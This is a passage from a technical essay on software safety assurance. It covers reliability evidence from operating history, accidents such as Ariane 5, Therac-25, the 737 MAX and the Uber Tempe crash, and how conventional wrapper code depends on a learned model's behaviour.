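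Safety is easier to show for software that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, because the evidence depends on the number of demands, and testers can sometimes simulate demands much faster than they arise. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system receives one input a month, but testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, so it needs only 16 days of testing. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input and that someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. For a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands, the same 95% calculation requires 30,000 demands without a failure, which may be practical for a simple function.

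### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/t bound applies only if the software has not changed, its operational profile (the kinds of input it receives and how often it receives each) is the same as before, and someone noticed every failure.

Changes to the software matter because a correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that, in some large systems with a long history of corrections, the next correction was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Many of the remaining faults may also cause errors very rarely. In data they cite on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A strict engineer therefore starts the record again after each change. A more lenient one may keep part of the old record, but needs a separate argument that the change can't affect the rest of the program.

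The operational profile is a bigger problem. IEC 61508 uses the phrase "sufficiently close", but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the calculation requires identical inputs with identical frequencies. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. If that combination never arose in the old application but occasionally arises in the new one, the program will fail repeatedly, even though the inputs otherwise match.

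Nobody can show that two real sets of inputs are identical, so taken literally this condition would rule out almost every claim. It is more useful as a warning that when an engineer judges conditions to be "sufficiently close", the 95% does not include the chance that this judgement is wrong.

It's also easy to miss an input altogether. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A record collected where GPS always worked would not have shown this dependence.

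Software that retains earlier inputs, as the lookout's tracker does, needs particular care. Ladkin and Littlewood propose treating everything a program receives between restarts as a single input. For a shutdown function that resets after each use, this is a short sequence that may well recur, but for a tracker that restarts only in port, it is every echo from an entire voyage, in order, which is much less likely to recur.

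Ladkin's 2013 paper describes an invented case in which a sensor's good record does not carry over to a new plant. A manufacturer has 100 temperature sensors in service, with over half a million hours of combined use and no dangerous failures. That is more than enough to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours. A new customer's plant regularly reaches extreme conditions that the earlier plants reached only in emergencies. The sensor's design allows for these conditions, but some of its chips are now a newer type that reports more errors at once in extreme heat. These errors overflow the log and crash the software. In the earlier plants, operators always shut the plant down after an emergency, which restarted the sensor before the log could fill. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks.

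The record also has to contain every failure, and Analog Devices lists several reasons why it may not. A backup may hide a failure, staff may not report one that did no harm, and a software fault often disappears on restart before anyone can reproduce it. The recorded hours of use may also be too high if the manufacturer counts spares in storage. On a ship's bridge, an officer who sees another ship's track vanish for a few seconds can look out of the window, find the ship and carry on, and the manufacturer would probably never hear about it.

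### Combining past use with other evidence

Engineers usually know more about a program than how long it has run. They may have reviewed its code, proved some of its properties mathematically or built similar programs before. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with the record, starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it as the program runs for more hours.

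Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior belief with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like a record of a failures in b hours. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For someone who starts with no knowledge, the probability that a program will run another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, such a person should therefore give even odds on the next 1,000. Before any testing, someone whose prior belief is described by a = 1 and b = 1 million gives the program a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, this person gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,001,000, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

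A strong prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, perhaps from the development team's earlier projects. If all n of those projects succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But a project counts as a success only if the finished product met the extreme target, which is itself hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence would improve confidence, but not dramatically.

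Littlewood and Strigini later argued, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. They call the probability that a program has no faults the probability of perfection. Ladkin and Littlewood point to research that combines this probability with operating history to obtain conservative but more practical predictions.

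The reason it helps is that a faulty program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a low failure rate will probably not fail soon. Let p be the probability that the program is perfect and λ its failure rate if it is not. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

(1 − p) e^(−λt₀) (1 − e^(−λt)) / (p + (1 − p) e^(−λt₀))

Suppose p is 90% and the program has run for a million hours without failing. Whatever the value of λ, the chance of a failure in the next million hours is at most 2.6%. If p is 50%, the chance is at most 17%. Without any prior knowledge, it would be 50%.

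The conclusion then depends on whether 90% is a fair figure for p. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody systematically collects the data that would help, such as how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. Some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults because they think such figures invite self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which methods give better assurance need some way to compare them, and probability is the natural one. Both sides can accept that an invented p is worthless. No amount of data on p would remove a further limitation, which is that a program can be perfect for one job and wrong for another.

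### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The official inquiry traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. The system's design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The software reported an error and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly independent parts. The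 main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

When engineers wrote the software, they identified seven variables for which such a conversion might cause an error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they judged that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values small enough. That was true for Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 project partners agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements. They also used a simulated version of the unit in tests of the complete system, since they considered the real one already qualified. According to the inquiry board, testing the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

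The technology and the function had stayed the same, and only the operating conditions had changed. The good record on Ariane 4 was genuine, but it provided no evidence about speeds that Ariane 4 never reached. Using the record to justify skipping tests did more harm, because the tests would have provided that evidence.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three of them. The standard account is a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

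AECL reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, in the Therac-25. Both earlier machines had independent hardware to prevent dangerous settings. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, leaving the beam at the much greater strength needed for X-rays while the rest of the machine was in position for electrons.

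After the Tyler accidents, a physicist found the same fault on the older Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers because the protective hardware cut off the beam. Users saw an electrical nuisance and had no reason to report a dangerous software failure. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about the software and the protective hardware together, and crediting it to the software alone meant counting software failures as successes.

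AECL made roughly this mistake in its safety analysis of March 1983. It excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that simulator testing and field use had reduced them, and an error of this kind later caused the Tyler accidents. AECL did include computer faults due to hardware, and it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure.

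### The Boeing 737 MAX and the rules on changed aircraft

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 as a derivative of the 737, which had been in service since the 1960s. Much of the design had a long and well-documented record, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) did not. MCAS was conventional software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles.

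MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents, the sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to operate at low speed as well as high speed, and had increased the most it could move the stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

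In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. The pilots in the test therefore did not face the several alerts that such a reading would also set off. The accident crews faced those alerts and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

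The link to the older aircraft also affected how Boeing presented MCAS. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees had proposed in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because they were concerned that calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and more pilot training. The comparison had some basis, since speed trim also moved the stabiliser, but it drew attention to the familiar mechanism and away from the new authority that software had over it. In the terms of the FAA's guidance, MCAS used technology close to that of earlier 737s to perform a substantially different function.

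US law allows a manufacturer to change an approved aircraft without bringing every part up to current standards. The main test is whether the change is "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not retain its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. If the change is not significant, the manufacturer can usually follow older requirements. As in European rail, this early decision determines how much scrutiny the change later receives.

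Congress responded to the accidents with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which includes a section on changed aircraft. In April 2024, the FAA set up an advisory committee on the subject, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which made 14 recommendations that December. The FAA asked for more detail in July 2025, and the committee replied a year later with its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

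Several proposals address changes that accumulate gradually. The committee wants manufacturers to account for all earlier relevant changes to the baseline aircraft when they judge whether a new change is significant. It also wants a clearer rule for when an aircraft has changed enough to need an entirely new certificate. Under the current regulation, that decision depends on how extensive the proposed change is. Under the committee's version, the FAA would compare the resulting aircraft with a reference design, so a manufacturer could not avoid that assessment by making a series of modest changes.

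The committee also recommends a standard method for identifying the parts that a change affects, which the manufacturer would repeat as the design develops. Such a method might have helped with MCAS, whose speed range and strength grew during development. The committee also asks for a clear definition of the "assumptions used for certification", because an invalid assumption makes a change significant. The effect of that definition depends on whether the FAA and manufacturers apply it to assumptions about people as well as machinery, since Boeing's critical assumption was about how quickly pilots would react.

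Adding definitions does not guarantee more scrutiny. A working group of aviation authorities from several countries criticised one of the committee's earlier definitions as complex and imprecise, and warned that it could lead to fewer changes being found significant. The committee agreed to simplify it. All of these proposals are still advice to the FAA, and the existing test for a significant change remained in force when the committee submitted them in July 2026.

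## Does the exemption hold for software around a learned model?

The case for exempting the lookout's conventional parts from detailed analysis is that they use familiar technology, they perform the same function as software that engineers have already accepted, and people use them in the same way. If all three are true, a full analysis would probably reveal little, so a lighter one is reasonable. The FAA's definition of a conventional system combines the same three conditions. Wrapper software almost always uses familiar technology, but whether it meets the other two conditions depends partly on the learned core, so analysts can't decide by reading the wrapper's code alone.

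### The three premises applied to the lookout

All six conventional parts use familiar technology, so the first premise holds.

Whether the tracker still has the same function depends on how one describes that function. The description "links successive detections into moving objects" fits both versions, but a missing detection means something different in each. A missing radar echo usually means that nothing there reflects the pulses strongly enough. A missing box from the detector means that the neural network has not recognised anything, which can happen with a ship in plain view. Both versions delete a track after five seconds without a detection. With the radar, this mostly removes objects that have gone, but with the camera it can also remove a ship that is still there.

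The confidence threshold looks much like the radar's minimum echo strength, but engineers can't calculate what it will miss. For the radar, they can calculate roughly how strong an echo to expect from a ship of a given size at a given distance, and therefore which ships the threshold will miss. The meaning of a confidence score of 0.6 depends on the detector's training, and engineers can find it only by testing the detector on images whose contents they know.

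The use has clearly changed, because the alarm now goes to a navigation system instead of an officer. The learned detector adds another difficulty, because each retraining can change the tracker's inputs again.

### The assumptions behind the wrapper's six jobs

Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this dependence in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. They were concerned with maintenance costs rather than safety. A learned model mixes its input signals, so changing one can alter the influence of all the others. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that moves data in and out of it, and they warned that glue code can lock in assumptions about the model. Each of the wrapper's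 six jobs depends on a different assumption.

Code that prepares inputs works only if it processes images the same way the developers did when they trained the detector. If they train a new detector on images at half the original size and the old code still shrinks them to a third, other ships will look too small and the detector may miss distant ones. Fixing a bug can also cause problems. If a fault in the camera driver has always made images slightly too dark, the detector will have learned from dark images, so correcting the driver could make it less accurate. Tools can check some of these assumptions automatically. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) attaches guarantees to common preprocessing functions, for example that a certain scaling function gives every feature a mean of zero. This guarantee holds for the data used to set the scaling, and for live data only if they are similar.

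A fixed threshold is valid only while scores keep their meaning. Suppose retraining a detector replaces the odds behind every score with their square root. A ship that scored 0.8, or odds of four to one, now scores 0.67, or odds of two to one. An object that scored 0.65 now scores 0.58, and the lookout's threshold of 0.6 discards it. The order of the scores has not changed, so both detectors will do equally well on a benchmark that depends only on that order. Sculley and colleagues warned that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when a model updates on new data.

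Parsing code relies on each output field keeping the same meaning. If type 3 meant "buoy" in the old detector and means "sailing boat" in the new one, the parser will accept the number but misidentify the object. Text output can cause the same problem. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) contains an illustrative report on a program that summarises support tickets, before and after a change of language model. The share of replies in the correct format falls only from 99.8% to 99.1%, but agreement with the intended ratings drops from 97.4% to 91.2%. In nine cases, the new model rates a top-priority ticket one level too low, an error that a format check alone would have missed.

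To keep state over time, the tracker needs nearly the same result for an unchanged object in successive images, which learned detectors often don't provide. *COVTrack++* (2026) reports that confidence scores vary between frames that look almost the same, which makes detections flicker and breaks up tracks. *Albireo* (2026) explains how a single missed frame can remove an object from the output for several frames. The tracker may delete the object at the miss, treat its return as a new, tentative object, and wait for several detections before reporting it. A tracker can instead keep an established object through a short gap, but in *Albireo*'s trials, allowing gaps of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

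Code that carries out actions assumes that the output is accurate enough for the action. Suppose the lookout estimates distance from the width of the detector's box. If a new detector consistently draws boxes 10% too narrow, every estimated distance will be 11% too long. A ship that will pass at 0.46 nautical miles will then appear to pass at 0.51, just outside the half-mile limit, and the alarm will not sound. A person looking at the boxes on a screen would probably see nothing wrong with them.

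Finally, fault-handling code works only on faults it can detect. The lookout's limiter keeps the ship on course if a proposed turn is missing or unreadable, but a turn based on a wrong detection is present and readable, so this check misses it. Time limits also depend on assumptions about how long processing takes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that recognises traffic signs from a moving car. Detection and tracking took 37 milliseconds on average in controlled tests and 66 milliseconds on the road. A fault handler with a 60-millisecond limit would allow enough time for the average in controlled tests but not for the average on the road.

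### The same tracker at two failure rates

A short formula gives the effect of a changed operational profile. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the different kinds of input in the profile, and f₁, f₂ and so on the fraction of each kind on which the program fails. Then

failure rate per input = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

The program's code determines each f. Whatever supplies its inputs determines each p.

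Suppose the tracker stores a label for each object, such as "ship" or "buoy", and loses the object in 10% of label changes. In the radar version, an officer enters the labels and occasionally corrects one, so a label changes once in 1,000,000 updates. The learned detector assigns a label in every image, and an object's label changes once in 1,000 updates. These numbers are invented for illustration.

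| | With the radar | With the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes per update | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the tracker fails at a change | 10% | 10% |
| Failures per update | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Updates per hour for one object | 1,440 | 36,000 |
| Average time between failures | 6,900 hours | 17 minutes |

The code is identical but fails a thousand times as often per update. The camera also supplies 25 times as many updates, so the tracker fails 25,000 times as often per hour.

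The radar column also shows how the tracker could have had no failures on record. On a ship that spends 6,000 hours a year at sea with one object always in view, the tracker would lose the object less than once a year, and the officer might not report the loss.

A failure every 17 minutes would be hard to miss in a sea trial, so rarer failures are more worrying. Suppose the new detector raises the frequency of some other failure from once in a million hours to once in a thousand. A trial of a few days would probably not reveal it, but 50 ships operating for a combined 300,000 hours a year would have about 300 such failures annually.

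Real labels may change more often than in the example. Mishra and colleagues measured how often their system's label for the same traffic sign changed between consecutive observations. When the system took a vote among the five most recent labels, the label changed 2.23% of the time, or about 22 times in 1,000. They then added a rule that locks a label once it has enough support and replaces it only if the evidence for another is clearly stronger. This reduced the rate to 0.69% and raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. The results come from night-time video of Indian roads, with 41 types of sign, so they are weak evidence of the rate for ships. They do show that how the wrapper handles unstable labels can make a large difference.

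The same experiments include a rare direct test of moving a wrapper from one learned model to another. Mishra and colleagues put their tracking, stabilising and filtering code around YOLO-TS, a detector built by other researchers. Precision rose, but accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%, and a standard detection score fell from 70.5% to 55.8%. One filtering rule labelled small objects that looked like advertisements as unknown. This suited the original system but relabelled 13.4% of YOLO-TS's boxes. The tracker also withheld 7.4% of YOLO-TS's detections, mostly ones with low confidence. The detection score counts "unknown" as an error, which exaggerates the loss for applications that can tolerate unknown objects. Even so, an engineer could not have predicted the result from the wrapper's performance with its first detector.

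### When lighter treatment is still justified

Engineers can sometimes verify explicit code for every possible input, which is a strong reply to the tracker calculation. If they prove that a program never fails, every f in the sum is zero and the frequencies no longer matter. The limiter is simple enough for this because its input is a single number, so engineers can check every case: turns within the limit, turns beyond it in either direction, and values that are not valid turns. In most programming languages, testing whether the special value "not a number" exceeds 30 returns false, so a carelessly written limiter would pass that value on. Complete verification finds this mistake, however rarely the value occurs.

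The reply succeeds if engineers have a written definition of the right result for every input, including inputs that a model that works correctly would never produce. For code that keeps state, the definition must also cover sequences of inputs. The lookout's tracker receives 50 images in the five seconds before it deletes a track. If each image shows an object as a ship, a buoy or not at all, there are 3⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 7 × 10²³. That is too many to test, although a mathematical proof might cover them all.

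The definition also has to match the real world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes software that provably keeps every recorded payment within a budget, but the proof does not establish that the seller charged no additional fees. In the lookout, engineers could prove that the tracker always deletes a track after five seconds without a detection, but they would still need evidence from the detector that the other ship has gone. A similar proof would have succeeded for the Mars Polar Lander's software, since it met its written requirements.

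Another reply is that some parts can't cause harm. Suppose the developer adds a logger that saves each detection for engineers to study later. If the logger fails completely, the ship steers as before, so a detailed analysis would be wasted. This is correct if no other program reads the logger's files during the voyage and the logger can't slow or stop the rest of the system. A logger on the same computer might fill the disk or take processing time from the detector. Mishra and colleagues list simultaneous logging among the likely reasons their system ran more slowly on the road, though they did not measure how much it contributed.

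The developer must also find out who uses the logs. Sculley and colleagues warned about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. If another team later trains the next detector on the saved detections, an error in the logger can reach the ship through the new model. The logger then needs more analysis, even though its code and its place on the ship haven't changed.

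Another objection is that analysing everything wastes effort. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues note that analysts can examine traditional software component by component if it has well-defined modules, but that this approach suits neural networks poorly. If the learned core is harder to understand, it seems sensible to spend most of the time there. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (2024), Devoid and Middendorf also call for specialised analysis of the learned component, because they expect ordinary software safety work to miss its hazards. They give no data for this conclusion, and they have an interest in it because their company performs such analyses. But their process also examines how wrong inputs and outputs pass between the model and the rest of the system, and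 they want software engineers and AI specialists to do that part together.

This objection is sound as long as the lighter treatment still covers the connection to the model. Analysts can leave the tracker's internal arithmetic to ordinary reviews and tests, and spend their time on how the tracker depends on the detector. For the lookout, that means writing six short lists of assumptions and testing each assumption, which takes much less work than six full hazard analyses. Exempting the tracker from both the assumption tests and the full analysis would be a mistake.

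### Contracts between the model and the code

Software engineers can already record such assumptions in a contract. *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services* (2026) explains that a contract states what a component requires from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. If something goes wrong, the contract shows which side failed to meet its obligation. A contract for the lookout's detector might require daylight and visibility of at least two nautical miles. In return, it might guarantee that the label for the same ship changes at most once in 1,000 images and that the box is within 5% of the correct width. The tracker's analysts could then use these figures instead of guessing.

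Most interfaces between models and code specify much less than this, often only the output format. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a useful interface specifies far more than a format, and a component should report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. That would only partly solve the problem of invisible faults, because a detector can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and the code that receives "unknown" needs a safe response to it. The radar version's tracker has no such response, because the radar never sent "unknown".

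It is harder to show that a learned model satisfies its part of the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which set bounds on the output of a perception system that engineers cannot specify exactly. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. If the real output stays within the bounds, engineers can reason about the rest of the system with ordinary mathematics. But they can check this condition only against recorded inputs and outputs, because the perception system depends on its environment in complex ways. The proof about the conventional software therefore relies on a condition that has been checked only on a sample of the model's behaviour.

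A component can also satisfy its contract just because the contract's assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as an assumption A and a guarantee G, and calculates the probability that "if A, then G" is true of a simulated run. That statement is true whenever A is false. If the lookout's contract assumes daylight, the detector satisfies it at night no matter how many ships it misses. Analysts therefore also need to know how often the assumption is false, and what the ship does in those cases.

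### When a new model reopens the screening

Suppose the analysts find that the detector satisfies the tracker's assumptions, so they exempt the tracker. A year later, the developer installs a retrained detector. A process that screens only changed code will skip the tracker because nobody has edited it, even though the new detector may not satisfy those assumptions.

Developers who use a language model over the internet can make this kind of change by editing one line. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes the common practice of replacing only the model's identifier in an existing program, assuming the newer model will do everything at least as well.

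Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested that assumption on three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 benchmark questions 50 times, changing only the model identifier. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had higher average scores than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but was reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each. To check their procedure, Xu and Wu shuffled the results between models and found essentially no false changes. The shares would probably be smaller for easier work, because they chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers.

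Their next comparison, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, is especially relevant to code that parses model output. The score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A program that needs the exact format would fail more often, even though a person reading the replies might see no decline.

Developers can't easily predict which inputs a new model will handle worse than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several possible warning signs, including each model's confidence, and found that none worked best across all tasks. Testing the new model on the application's own inputs is therefore hard to avoid.

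Many developers seem to do little of it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to replace language models withdrawn by their providers. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether old behaviour still works), and 11% of the changes added a line of checking code. These figures are rough, since only 62% of a hand-checked sample were genuine replacements and some developers test without mentioning it. Open-source projects are also a poor guide to what shipbuilders do. But Kim's examples show that familiar fault-handling code can hide a problem. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the program concealed the error that the withdrawn model caused, as when a program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

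The usual advice, repeated in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to stay on one version of the model where possible and rerun the tests after any update. A shipowner who runs the detector on board can keep the same version for as long as the computer lasts. Customers of an online model can't, because the provider eventually withdraws it and may change it without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked one model for the same database function on two consecutive days. The result passed all their tests on the first day but failed a security test on the second. They suspected an unannounced update, but they used only 25 prompts and ran each one three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the difference.

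A change of hardware can have a similar effect. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) lists differences in numerical precision, the order of operations and the compiler among the causes of faults in the low-level routines that carry out a neural network's arithmetic. A developer who moves the lookout's detector to a new processor might therefore get slightly different scores from the same parameters. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a contract format that identifies the exact model file and routines by their digital fingerprints. If either changes, the contract visibly no longer applies. An exemption for the tracker could include the detector's fingerprint in the same way.

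Developers need not repeat the whole analysis to screen the wrapper again. Chishti and colleagues propose a "compatibility gate", which tests each new model against its users' written limits, separately for each kind of risk, and triggers a review if the model breaks any of them. For the lookout, the developer could run the same recorded voyages through the old and new detectors and compare the scores, box widths, delays and frequency of label changes. If the new detector stays within the limits that the tracker's analysts relied on, their exemption can stand. Someone still has to choose those limits, and Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose theirs by intuition.

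### Code written by AI

Much new conventional software now comes from AI coding assistants, which makes "established technology" harder to interpret. In Kim's collection, 43% of the changes listed an assistant as a co-author, although that figure does not measure how much of the code the assistant wrote, and Kim draws no conclusion from it. A tracker that an assistant wrote last week consists of the same kinds of instructions as one that engineers wrote 20 years ago, so its technology is just as familiar and engineers can read, test and verify it in the same way. However, the new tracker has no operating record, and the process that produced it may have little.

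The missing record matters because engineers often rely on the process when they cannot verify the code completely. Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a team with eight successes a 90% chance of another, assuming the next project is of the same kind. If an assistant now writes most of the code and the team only reviews it, the eight successes are weaker evidence. If they count for nothing, the rule gives 50%. The new process may well be better, but the old projects cannot establish that. A record for the new process is also hard to build because the assistants change. Kim cites reports that language models now stay in service for six to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months.

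There is still little direct evidence about the quality of AI-written code. *ProdPilot* (2026) presents a tool for "vibe-coded" projects, in which people describe what they want and an AI writes the program. An audit that used the tool on 499 real repositories found 7,407 violations of its rules for software that is ready for use, about 15 per repository. That count depends on the tool's own rules, and without a matching audit of human-written projects, we can't tell from it whether AI-written code is worse. Still, the audit is a reason not to assume that such code has had the reviews and tests that "established practice" normally implies.

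For the lookout, the origin of the code matters most if the developer asks an assistant to rewrite the old tracker, perhaps to make it faster. The new version might pass every existing test and still handle a label change differently, because officers corrected labels so rarely that nobody wrote a test for it. The rewritten tracker would be a new program even if it kept the old name, so the old tracker's years of service with the radar would no longer be evidence that it is reliable.

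## What have accidents and defect studies found in the conventional code?

Many published faults in AI systems lie in the conventional code or in its connection to the learned core. Some are ordinary programming mistakes. Others are connection faults, in which the wrapper works as its developers intended but relies on something the core does not provide, such as a stable label. Companies often don't say which components are learned, so deciding where a fault lay sometimes takes judgement.

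### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system and was testing with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no failures during the trip.

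The system put each object it detected into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. But when the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also treated "other" objects as stationary.

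The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
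| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the system discarded them each time it changed her label. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would, so keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

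The NTSB does not say whether the classifier was a learned model, though such classifiers usually are. The rule that discarded the history was a design decision, and it would have done much less harm if labels had rarely changed. This was therefore mainly a connection fault, like the one in the lookout's tracker, which loses objects when their labels change.

A separate rule suppressed braking for one second in an emergency while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required it to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

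After the delay, the system would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it. This part of the wrapper correctly implemented a faulty specification.

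The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how the late prediction affected the car's ability to stop in time. Under Uber's limits, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From 44.6 mph, the car would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42. When the system first classed the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and could have stopped. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 to stop.

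The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. If the car had started to brake within those limits at 1.2 seconds, without the delay, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Police determined that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It did not name either rule as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. Like the Therac-25's developer, Uber had also removed an independent protection by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes this to possible interference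 between the Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber changed several things at once, the company's own claim does not show how much keeping the history would have helped.

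### Recalls of self-driving software

Companies that recall vehicles in the United States file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, even if they fix the fault with a software update. These reports cover cars that carry the public, but some explain causes better than others.

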